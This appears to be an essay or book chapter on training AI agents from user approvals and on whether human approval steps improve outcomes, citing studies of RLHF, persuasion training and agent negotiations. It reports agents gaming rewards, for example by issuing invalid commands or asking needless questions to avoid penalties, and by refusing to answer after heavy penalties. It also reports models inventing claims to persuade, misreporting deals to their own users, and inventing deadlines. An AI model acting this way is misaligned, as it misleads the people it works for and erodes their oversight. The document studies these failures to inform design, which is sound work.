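A provider that records what users accept can also use those records to train its agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different behaviours, each earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more common. If the reward comes from users saying yes, training favours whatever raises the acceptance rate.

An agent can raise its acceptance rate by proposing better options, by holding back proposals that users might refuse, or by presenting its proposals so that users accept more of them. Suppose an agent makes 60 good proposals and 40 bad ones, and its users accept only the good ones. Accepting a good proposal is worth 1 to the user, and accepting a bad one is worth −1. Each change in the table raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 80%.

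| What changes | Proposals made | Accepted | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 bad proposals become good | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| The agent drops 25 bad proposals | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| The agent drops 35 bad proposals and 40 good ones | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 bad proposals look good | 100 | 80 | 40 |

A developer who looks only at the acceptance rate can't tell these four changes apart, so the best outcome looks the same as the one in which users approve 20 bad proposals.

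### When a proposal is worth making

Suppose an acceptance earns the agent a reward of *a*, a refusal carries a penalty of *b*, and making no proposal earns nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward from proposing is

*ap* − *b*(1 − *p*)

If an accepted proposal earns a reward *a*, a rejected one incurs a penalty *b*, and the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for proposing is positive when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). With no penalty, any proposal with some chance of acceptance is worth making, so the agent learns to propose constantly. If the penalty equals the reward, a proposal is worth making only when its chance of acceptance is above 50%. If the penalty is nine times the reward, that chance must be above 90%, and the agent learns to propose only what is almost certain to pass.

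The formula doesn't depend on why the user accepts. If the agent raises *p* from 40% to 50%, it earns the same extra reward whether it found a better flight or described the same flight more flatteringly. An agent that already picks well from the available flights may therefore gain more by changing its wording than by trying to pick better.

A fixed reward also does not reflect how much a proposal is worth. Suppose a coding agent finds a redesign that would save the user a week, but the user has only a 10% chance of accepting it. With a reward of 0.75 for acceptance and a penalty of 0.25 for rejection, proposing the redesign yields −0.15 on average, so the agent learns not to mention it.

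### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the feature on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

Cursor's simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward from showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the suggestion's size. Otherwise a one-word completion would get the same reward as a whole function, and the model could score well by suggesting only easy words.

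An earlier approach hid weak suggestions with a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. A filter can only hide what the model produces, and Cursor wanted to change the model itself.

Cursor's training method needs replies to suggestions from the current version of the model, because replies to an older version's suggestions don't directly show how to improve the new one. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

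The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain came from fewer rejections. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for instance, rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have made. This helps someone trying to type, but the model seems to have mainly learned when to show nothing.

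GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in characters that users accepted and kept, and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Neither figure shows whether the accepted code was any good. Counting only what users keep excludes suggestions that they accept and then delete, but a faulty line that nobody notices still counts as a success.

### When it is safer not to try

Cursor later trained its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a comparison run with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

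Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so they never earned a negative reward. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted those examples as failures. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

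In the off-switch game, an agent asks because it is unsure what the user wants, but Composer had a reason to ask whenever it doubted its own work, even if the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. In both of these failures the reward did not capture what users wanted, and Cursor had to find that out by watching the agent's behaviour.

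In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured how large a penalty can get before a model stops trying to answer. In one experiment, a small language model answered primary-school maths problems, earning 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. About 70% of its answers were right before training, so answering should score higher on average than "I don't know" as long as the penalty is below about 2.3. After training with a penalty of about 9, the model answered "I don't know" to at least 97% of the problems.

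With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the limit, the model kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute such cases to the model improving during training, which can make trying worthwhile before it gives up. They tested this on a logic task where the model could take a guaranteed reward for an unchecked claim or attempt an answer that might earn more. One version rewarded an attempt only if a checker confirmed it. The other rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate.

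They compared nine pairs of runs in which attempts initially earned less reward than the unchecked claim. With random rewards, the model gave up in all nine. With the checker, it kept trying in five, gave up in two and ended somewhere in between in two. Approvals from users who don't read proposals resemble the random reward, because the agent gets no extra reward for improving.

A developer can reduce the risk by starting with generous rewards for trying and cutting them once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, a model trained this way gave honest answers at least 67% of the time. Without the generous start, the rate fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%. Too generous a reward causes the opposite problem. When the reward for finding bugs was very high, two coding models reported bugs in about half of the programs that had none.

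### Asking again after a refusal

An agent may also raise its chance of approval by repeating the same proposal. If a user wrongly approves a bad proposal 5% of the time and judges each attempt independently, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64% for 20 attempts.

Whether an agent learns to persist depends on how the developer scores refusals. If each attempt has a 5% chance of approval, the task earns 1 for ending in approval, and refusals carry no penalty, then allowing 20 attempts instead of one raises the expected reward from 0.05 to 0.64. With the reward from Cursor's example, each attempt earns −0.2 on average, so the agent does better not to make the proposal.

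The 64% figure also depends on each judgement being independent of the last. But a user who spots a fault once will probably spot it again. In every row of the next table, 5% of users approve the bad proposal the first time they see it.

| How mistakes are spread among users | Approved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every user errs 5% of the time | 64% |
| Half err 10% of the time, the rest never | 44% |
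| One in ten errs half of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| One in twenty always errs, the rest never | 5% |

The more the mistakes are concentrated in a few users, the less an agent gains from persistence. But changing the proposal or its description can make a user's judgements less alike from one attempt to the next, which brings the chance of approval closer to 64%. Tiredness raises the chance further. If the error rate starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point with each attempt, the chance of approval within 20 attempts is about 87%.

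Software that records refusals can block an identical proposal, which brings the chance of approval back to 5%. It needs to compare what the actions would do, since an agent can describe the same action differently. It could also show users their earlier refusals, so that they don't unknowingly approve something they have already turned down.

But blocking every repeat would make mistaken refusals permanent. Suppose again that the user judges each attempt independently, and wrongly refuses a good proposal 10% of the time.

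| Attempts allowed | Good proposal approved | Bad proposal approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 14% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 64% |

The second attempt helps good proposals more than bad ones, but the third mostly helps bad ones. In this example, a limit of two attempts corrects most mistaken refusals without giving a persistent agent many chances.

### Charging for each proposal

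A penalty for each proposal can discourage an agent from sending the user weak ones. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) studies this incentive in drug approval. A company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, has to pay for a clinical trial, and profits only if the regulator approves the drug.

In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), an agent that stays out gets 0, one that wins approval gets *R* − *C*, and one that fails gets −*C*, where *R* is the reward for approval and *C* is the price of the trial. The agent should therefore submit only if its chance of approval is greater than *C*/*R*.

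Cursor's example has this form, with *R* at 1 and *C* at 0.25. A developer can subtract a fixed amount from a software agent's training reward for every proposal it makes.

Suppose approval is worth 100 to the agent, and the user approves 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. The table shows the agent's expected gain from a proposal.

| Agent's estimate that the proposal is good | No charge | Charge of 10 | Charge of 50 |
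|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −5 | −45 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 37.5 | −2.5 |
| 100% | 90 | 80 | 40 |

A charge of 10 deters only proposals that the agent is almost sure are bad. A charge of 50 deters proposals with less than about a 53% chance of being good, and a charge above 90 deters all proposals.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) analysed the same trade-off for agents that also choose how much evidence to collect. They proved that only agents whose products exceed a certain quality take part, and that a stricter test raises this cut-off. A stricter test therefore also excludes some effective products, especially those that would earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. A flat charge per proposal could similarly discourage an AI agent from making small but useful proposals, if smaller proposals earn smaller rewards when approved.

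A regulator can do better by letting agents choose between contracts with different charges, rewards and standards of proof. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) proved that a regulator can design these contracts so that each agent's choice reveals how confident it is. The regulator can then apply the standard best suited to that agent, as if it had known the agent's confidence from the start.

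Suppose an agent can make a low-stakes proposal, which earns 1 if the user accepts and −1 if not, or a high-stakes one, which earns 2 if the user accepts and −4 if not. Staying silent earns 0. The agent should choose high stakes when the chance of acceptance is above 75%, low stakes when it is between 50% and 75%, and silence when it is below 50%. The user can then read the low-stakes proposals more carefully, because the agent is less sure that they will be accepted.

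The charge needs to apply to each attempt. If a single payment of 10 bought 20 independent attempts, a bad proposal would bring in about 64 on average, for a profit of 54. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) presents contracts that avoid this problem even when an agent pays once and decides when to stop collecting evidence.

Their contracts use a running score of all the evidence so far. The score starts at 1, and for a worthless product it behaves at best like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20. So if the regulator approves only at a score of 20, a worthless product has at most a 5% chance of approval, however long the agent keeps adding evidence. If the agent must pay 10 to enter, it can't expect to profit from a worthless product as long as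 the reward for approval is at most 200. When an agent repeats a refused proposal, an approval step could likewise weigh the new evidence together with the evidence behind earlier refusals.

All these contracts rely on a test that can tell good proposals from bad ones. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a harmful proposal in the example above would still earn the agent about 76 on average after a charge of 10. A charge deters bad proposals only if the user is likely to refuse them.

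### More convincing without being more correct

Training on approval can make bad proposals harder to recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early evidence of this. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The training raised approval but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. On programming tasks, people's error rate in judging the model's answers rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. With a more accurate reward, the model misled people far less and its answers became more correct.

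*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. When the model judged the conversations before learning how the purchase turned out, training raised satisfaction but made the customer's average outcome worse than buying nothing. In one case, the trained assistant said two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although neither did.

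The researchers also trained a version on judgements that the simulated customer made after seeing the outcome, then tested both versions with 200 people. They scored each outcome 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed to meet the requirement, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
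| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both assistants at first, so their immediate ratings did not show that one assistant was leading its users into bad purchases.

Reactions from everyday users have similar problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which users attached to about 0.1% of messages. In a live test, the version that gave this goal a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the original, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, though helpfulness fell only a little in the version with the small weight. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and excessive training produced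 repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users often give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying questions that led to it. A reward based on thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over questions, whereas Composer's reward had favoured questions over edits. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers used these signals only to help rank candidate answers, not as a direct training reward.

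Training a model to persuade creates a more extreme version of the same incentive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined more than 466,000 factual claims from 91,000 conversations and found that training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's tactics change. One language model played the prosecutor and another played a juror, using records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence provided, but its reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror towards a conviction.

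With a juror who started 90% sure of acquittal, 100 rounds of training raised the smaller prosecutor's average effect on the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, so they could have helped the prosecutor too, but the reward did not favor them over invented claims. People might be harder to fool than this simulated juror.

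As training went on, the models got worse at recognising that their own claims were false, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial, so some of their false claims were not deliberate lies.

### What training remedies achieve

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies for dishonest tactics. Explaining which tactics were acceptable and training on honest examples first reduced dishonesty at the start, but the effect faded once the model was again rewarded only for changing the juror's belief. Teaching the model to recognise invented claims made it nearly perfect at spotting them but barely changed its behaviour, so it could still use false claims.

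Penalizing each type of dishonest tactic worked better, cutting the number of dishonest tactics by more than half. Combining the penalty with clear guidance and honest examples from a stronger model worked best, with cuts of 72% for one model and 60% for the other. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty. This remedy requires a reliable way to identify dishonesty, which was easier here because each trial had a fixed list of evidence. A developer could similarly check a travel agent's claims against a hotel's listing, but many claims have no record to check against.

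The method that Liang and colleagues used delays the customer's feedback until the customer has seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A separate model simulates this outcome without seeing what the assistant said, so the assistant can't improve it by exaggerating. Simulating whether a television has 8K resolution is fairly easy, but predicting the effects of a long or complicated plan is much harder. Where real outcomes arrive quickly, developers can use those instead, such as whether a customer returns a product or a programmer keeps an edit.

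In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the harm from flawed feedback by telling the model how flawed the feedback was. The model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and the reward sometimes favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a setting it had never seen in training.

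On average, the model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Results varied widely between runs, and the method failed in three of nine. In a second test, the researchers trained a model on politically biased articles and measured how even-handed it was afterwards. It scored 64.8% when the bias was described during training and 49.8% when it wasn't, but the original model had scored 82.0% before this training.

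## Whether the user's involvement improves the result

An approval step rests on the assumption that the user's involvement improves the outcome. Two experiments from 2026 tested this in negotiations, with results that seem to conflict. In one, groups of people gained most when they could hand their moves to an AI they couldn't overrule. In the other, agents won better deals when a user took part.

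### Trading chips with an AI's help

In the first experiment, Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play a three-player chip-trading game. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but players have different, private values for the other colours. Each player makes three offers during the game. If both other players accept an offer, the computer randomly picks one of those two players to complete the trade.

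Trades create value because a chip can be worth more to one player than to another. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to the proposer and 60 cents to a second player, while a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the proposer trades nine red chips for seven green ones, the proposer gains $1.70 and the other player gains $1.90. If they cautiously swap three for three, they gain only 90 cents and 30 cents. An earlier study of the same game without AI found that people favoured cautious, even swaps and missed much of the possible gain.

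Each participant played one game with each kind of help, in random order, and decided on every turn whether to use it. The Advisor recommended moves, the Coach commented on the player's drafts, and the Delegate moved without asking. All three used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
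| Offers made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Accepted trades per game | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Value created per trade | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |
| Group's share of the largest possible gain | 54% | 56% | 62% |

The other 21% of players wanted no AI. Players who preferred the Advisor mostly said that it helped them do well, and many also liked keeping control. But the human-only groups in the earlier study also reached 54% of the possible gain, so access to the Advisor made no measurable difference.

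Groups with access to the Delegate did 8.4 percentage points better than the human-only groups. If access had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. However, Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with the human-only groups, which made a chance finding more likely. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 10%, above the usual 5% limit for significance. The human-only groups also came from an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, but its participants may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

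The time limit may also have favoured the Delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Players with an Advisor or a Coach had to read its response and finish their offer in the time left, while the Delegate made the move itself.

### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to what they call the "human filter". People who made the final decision themselves often ignored the AI's suggestions or made them more cautious, so fewer of its better offers reached the other players.

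When players asked the Advisor for an offer, they sent it unchanged 71% of the time. About half of their changes made the trade smaller, and just over a third made it larger. The Coach had less influence. Only 31% of players changed an offer after reading its comments, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

This filter is weaker than it sounds, though. Players asked the Advisor for a recommendation on 55% of their offers and submitted 71% of those recommendations unchanged, so about 39% of all offers in Advisor games were exactly what the AI had recommended. In Delegate games, the AI made 49% of the offers. The difference of about ten percentage points is modest, and the accepted trades suggest it wasn't the main reason for the gap in results.

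| Accepted offers | Advisor games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Made with the AI: number | 158 | 160 |
| Made with the AI: value per trade | $3.20 | $3.29 |
| Made by hand: number | 157 | 186 |
| Made by hand: value per trade | $2.68 | $3.11 |

Offers made with the AI's help created a total of about $506 in the Advisor games and $526 in the Delegate games. Offers made by hand created $420 and $578, respectively. Nearly nine-tenths of the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor came from offers in which the AI had no direct part. If players had made the Advisor's recommendations much worse, the gap should have appeared mainly in the AI-assisted trades.

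Players who made the AI's offers more cautious weren't necessarily making a mistake either. In Advisor games, the other players accepted about 40% of the offers made with the AI's help and nearly half of those made by hand. The AI-assisted offers created more value when accepted, so both kinds averaged about $1.30 per offer made. Proposing a smaller trade may have been a reasonable way to improve the odds of acceptance.

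Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bold offers improved the market for everyone. Players in Delegate games who made all their offers by hand ended up with 21.6% more than players in the human-only groups, and did slightly better than the players who used the Delegate. But the gain over the human-only groups just missed the usual standard for significance, and after correction the probability of such a result by chance was 16%. Players also chose for themselves whether to use the AI. Good bargainers may have been especially reluctant to give up control, in which case the effect of their skill would look like a benefit from other people's AI.

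The Advisor games somewhat support this second explanation. AI-assisted trades were almost as common and as valuable there as in the Delegate games, yet players who worked by hand did no better than the human-only groups. An experiment that randomly assigned some players to the Delegate, instead of letting them choose, could separate the two explanations.

The best-supported conclusion is that being able to review and change the AI's offers didn't measurably improve results, though players liked it. The evidence that reviewing made results worse is much weaker.

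### When the other side knows about the AI

Players in the chip game couldn't tell which offers came from an AI, so the experiment measured the quality of the offers alone. People may respond less favorably to an agent that openly acts for its user.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured this with 2,234 people in another three-player game. The players had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, so any difference in treatment came from the label.

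In groups with both human and AI labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. When a human-labelled player faced one opponent of each kind, the first offer gave an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI were included in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human. Most of the loss came from worse terms rather than from being left out of deals, and it persisted in deals that all three players accepted.

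Some participants read that the AI was acting on behalf of a person. Godazgar and colleagues expected this to reduce the penalty, but it made little difference. The penalty was 14.8 pence per round for these "delegates" and 16 pence for independent AIs, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

This complicates the comparison between the Advisor and the Delegate. Other players may still see a user as a human counterpart if the user approves an offer and sends it in their own name, but perhaps not if the user openly delegates. In that case, staying involved could help the user even if they never improved an offer. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the penalty may be smaller in a game like chip trading, where a larger trade can benefit both sides.

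### Negotiating with a user in the loop

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared negotiations between AI agents with and without a user. They ran each combination of seven games and eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek 100 times in each condition, for a total of 11,200 negotiations. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

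When a user was involved, the agent had to ask what the user wanted instead of starting with a written description of it. The user could give instructions before the negotiation, answer questions during it, and accept or refuse the final deal. If the user refused, the agents kept negotiating. The user could see messages from their own agent but not those between the two agents. In the main comparison, only one side had a user, and Pan and colleagues measured that side's payout.

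| Game | What the two sides negotiated | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | How to split $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | An engineer's hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | The price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood for two campers | +1.0%, not significant |
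| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | −0.7%, not significant |

The average gain was 13.7%. It varied by model, from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, the only model without a significant gain.

In the first five games, every extra dollar one side won came from the other (in Service Contract, the score counted only the hourly rate). The user therefore gained at the other side's expense, unless more negotiations ended in a deal. If both sides had equally helpful users, they couldn't both win a larger share.

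The last two games are different because the sides can help each other. In CaSiNo, one camper values a package of food at 4 points and water at 3, while the other has these values reversed. If the first camper trades a package of water for one of food, both gain a point. These two games are the closest to chip trading, and a user's involvement made no significant difference in either.

### Why instructions helped

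Pan and colleagues then limited what the user could do. One version of the user gave normal instructions at the start but answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved any deal. A fully passive user passed on its private information word for word without giving any instructions, then left everything to the agent and approved the result.

| User's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Agent misled its own user |
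|---|---|---|
| Full involvement | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Instructions at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% |

The gain disappeared with the passive user, who gave the agent all the facts it needed, so the benefit must have come from something other than the facts. A further test supports this, because the gain was about the same whether the agent had to ask an active user for the private information or received it directly and could still consult that user.

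Users mostly advised the agent on how to bargain. In one CaSiNo negotiation, the user told the agent to open with a "strong but negotiable" proposal, give up water before food or firewood, and keep its exact priorities secret. Agents with a fully involved user made more ambitious opening offers in some games, conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games, and made an average of five offers instead of three. Ambitious openings were moderately associated with better payouts, while smaller concessions were only weakly associated with them.

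A person might give less useful advice than GPT-5.6 Terra, which played the user and can work out a bargaining strategy. The experiment therefore partly measured the benefit of having one model advise another. When Pan and colleagues gave the user's role to Claude Sonnet 5 instead, the gain in Ultimatum across three agents fell from 24.9% to 10.8%, but the gain in Bike Sale rose from 14.8% to 19.8%. The result depends on who the user is, and someone who hates haggling might tell the agent to take the first reasonable offer.

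A developer could also write some of this advice into the agent's standing instructions. The user who spoke only at the start did something similar and produced about half of the full gain. The other half came from the user staying available, perhaps because they could then respond to offers nobody had foreseen.

### What the agent tells the user who approves

Involved users got better deals, but in 14.3% of negotiations the agent misled its own user at least once. The most common problem was misreporting (13% of negotiations), where the agent's account contradicted the other agent's messages or left out an important alternative. In about 3% the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, and in 2.5% it invented a reason to hurry. One agent told its user it would finalise the deal unless they objected within two minutes, although the game had no such limit.

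The rates differed greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9%. A language model identified these cases. It agreed fairly well with a human reviewer, but on a sample of only 20 negotiations, so the exact rates are less certain than the large number of runs suggests.

Misleading the user did not help the agent, since it had almost no correlation with payout. Agents also misled the passive user, who would have approved anything, so much of the behaviour was probably not a deliberate attempt to win approval. Pan and colleagues could not say what caused it.

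A user who can't see the negotiation has to rely on the agent's account of it, but at final approval the software also showed the exact terms of the deal. Two of the published transcripts show how much this helps.

In the first case, the other side offered the user two hats. The agent reported the offer as two hats and a ball, and the user told it to accept. In its private reasoning, the agent then noticed its mistake, but it told the user that the system was asking it to confirm a different deal from the one it had negotiated. Because the software displayed the real terms, the user saw that the ball was missing and refused. Without this final check, the agent would have closed a deal worth 6 points to a user who expected 7.

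In the second, two players were splitting $100. The user told the agent to offer the other side $42, and to pay $43 only if it refused. The agent agreed, then accepted $43 without offering $42. It told the user that the other side had "held firm at $43". The terms on the screen were correct, and the user approved them. The user lost at most a dollar, but could not tell from the screen that the agent had never offered $42.

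Seeing the exact terms therefore protects the user from a false description of the deal, but not from a false account of how the agent reached it. The user needs an accurate account to judge whether a better deal is still possible. For example, a user who wrongly believes that the other side has refused $42 has good reason to approve $43.

When Pan and colleagues showed users all the messages between the agents, in tests with four of the models, the agents still misled their users about as often as before, in 13.9% of negotiations compared with 13.4%. Some users may have spotted the errors, since these figures count what the agents said and not what the users believed, but the users' payouts didn't improve either.

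The same four models also negotiated without the final approval step. The user could still give instructions and answer questions, but the deal became final as soon as the agents agreed.

| Condition | Change in payout | Agent misled its own user |
|---|---|---|
| Full involvement | +24.0% | 13.4% |
| No final approval | +22.5% | 4.3% |
| Instructions at the start only | +18.6% | 9.7% |
| Passive | +0.9% | 8.5% |

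Almost all of the benefit came from what the user said before final approval. Final approval added 1.5 points to the gain, but the gains with and without it each have a margin of error of 1.3 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Payouts are higher than in the main experiment because this test used only some of the models and games.

Removing the approval step also cut misleading statements by about two-thirds, partly because the agent describes the deal when it asks for approval, and without that request it has one less chance to describe it wrongly. Users without a veto weren't necessarily safer, though. The user in the hats-and-ball negotiation would have been worse off without the approval step, because that was when the error became apparent.

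### Informing the agent and filtering its proposals

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu and colleagues measured how much value a whole group created, while Pan and colleagues measured how much one side got. A user who tells an agent to bargain hard can win a larger share without increasing the total value. In the two games where both sides could gain from a good exchange, Pan and colleagues found no significant benefit from a user's involvement, much as Zhu and colleagues found none from the Advisor.

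The users also had different ways to influence the AI. In the chip game, players with an Advisor could change or ignore a recommendation, but they could not tell the AI what kind of offer they wanted before it made one. The simulated users could also tell the agent what to aim for and how to go about it, and nearly all of their gain came from doing so. When they only approved or refused the final deal, they added little or nothing.

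Users can achieve more by informing the agent than by refusing a proposal, because informing comes before the search. On the Lisbon trip, saying "leave after noon" at the start changes which packages the agent considers, while refusing the dawn flight removes only one package.

But the approval step had few bad proposals to stop in either experiment. The AI in the chip game had instructions never to propose a trade that would lose its player money. In the simulated negotiations, the agents had clear goals, and the worst usual outcome was no deal. A coding agent can delete a database, so one refusal may matter more than a hundred slightly better deals. The approval step has a poor record there too, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But average payouts in a bargaining game are little evidence of how well approval protects against rare disasters.

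The experiments also left out much of what real users know. Researchers assigned a value to every chip and every package of firewood, so the passive user could tell the agent everything relevant in one short reply. Someone planning a trip can't usually do this, because they may not realise how much they dislike changing planes until they see an itinerary with two changes. Looking at a proposal helps such a user work out what to tell the agent next, and an experiment with preset values can't measure that benefit.

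Both studies were also narrow. The chip game lasted nine turns between strangers who had no reason to protect a reputation, and Zhu and colleagues note that cautious, balanced trades might build trust in a longer relationship. Pan and colleagues included no human users. The most useful comparison, which nobody has yet run, would have real people brief a delegate beforehand, review its offers afterwards, or do both.

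### Experiments with everyday tasks

Two experiments tested real users on tasks closer to those people give to assistants. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to work with an AI agent on six tasks, such as booking a flight, setting an alarm or paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting its steps, while others had to use it as it was. Separately, some participants checked each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, explain what was wrong or choose a different one. The others let the agent carry out the whole plan. The study therefore shows what involvement can achieve when users can do much more than answer yes or no.

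Users made the agent more successful by repairing faulty plans and catching mistakes during the work, but in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Being involved also took a lot of mental effort and left users less confident in their decisions.

One would expect this pattern if users sometimes repair bad plans and sometimes spoil good ones. As a hypothetical example, a user's edits might fix 60% of the faulty plans and ruin 10% of the good ones.

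| Good plans before editing | Good plans after editing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 95% | 88.5% |

Editing helps when fewer than about 86% of the plans are already good. Above that, a user with the same skill does more harm than good. He et al. used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for the user to fix, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so the benefits they found could be smaller today.

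A user could avoid this problem by editing only the plans that need it, but that requires knowing which plans to trust. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and whether they trusted the agent's work in carrying it out. They counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted good work or distrusted faulty work. Neither editing the plan nor checking the actions made participants better at deciding what to trust, which He and colleagues suggest is because the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Working through a plan line by line may therefore make a user feel responsible for it without helping them judge whether it is right.

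The timing of a check also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation during a task with confirmation only at the end, in an experiment with 48 people. Confirmation during the task reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

More interruptions can save time because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent picks the wrong date in the second of ten steps, nine steps must be redone if the user notices at the end, but only two if the user checks after the third step. The study used a mathematical model to decide when a check was worth the interruption, so its result doesn't support asking at every step.

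The time saved is better evidence than the preference, because players in the chip game also liked the Advisor best and gained nothing measurable from it. Still, an early check has a practical advantage over a final one, because the user can still redirect the agent easily. In the simulated negotiations, too, a user who could respond to offers along the way gained more than one who spoke only at the start.

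## Changing what is approved, how the user replies and what silence means

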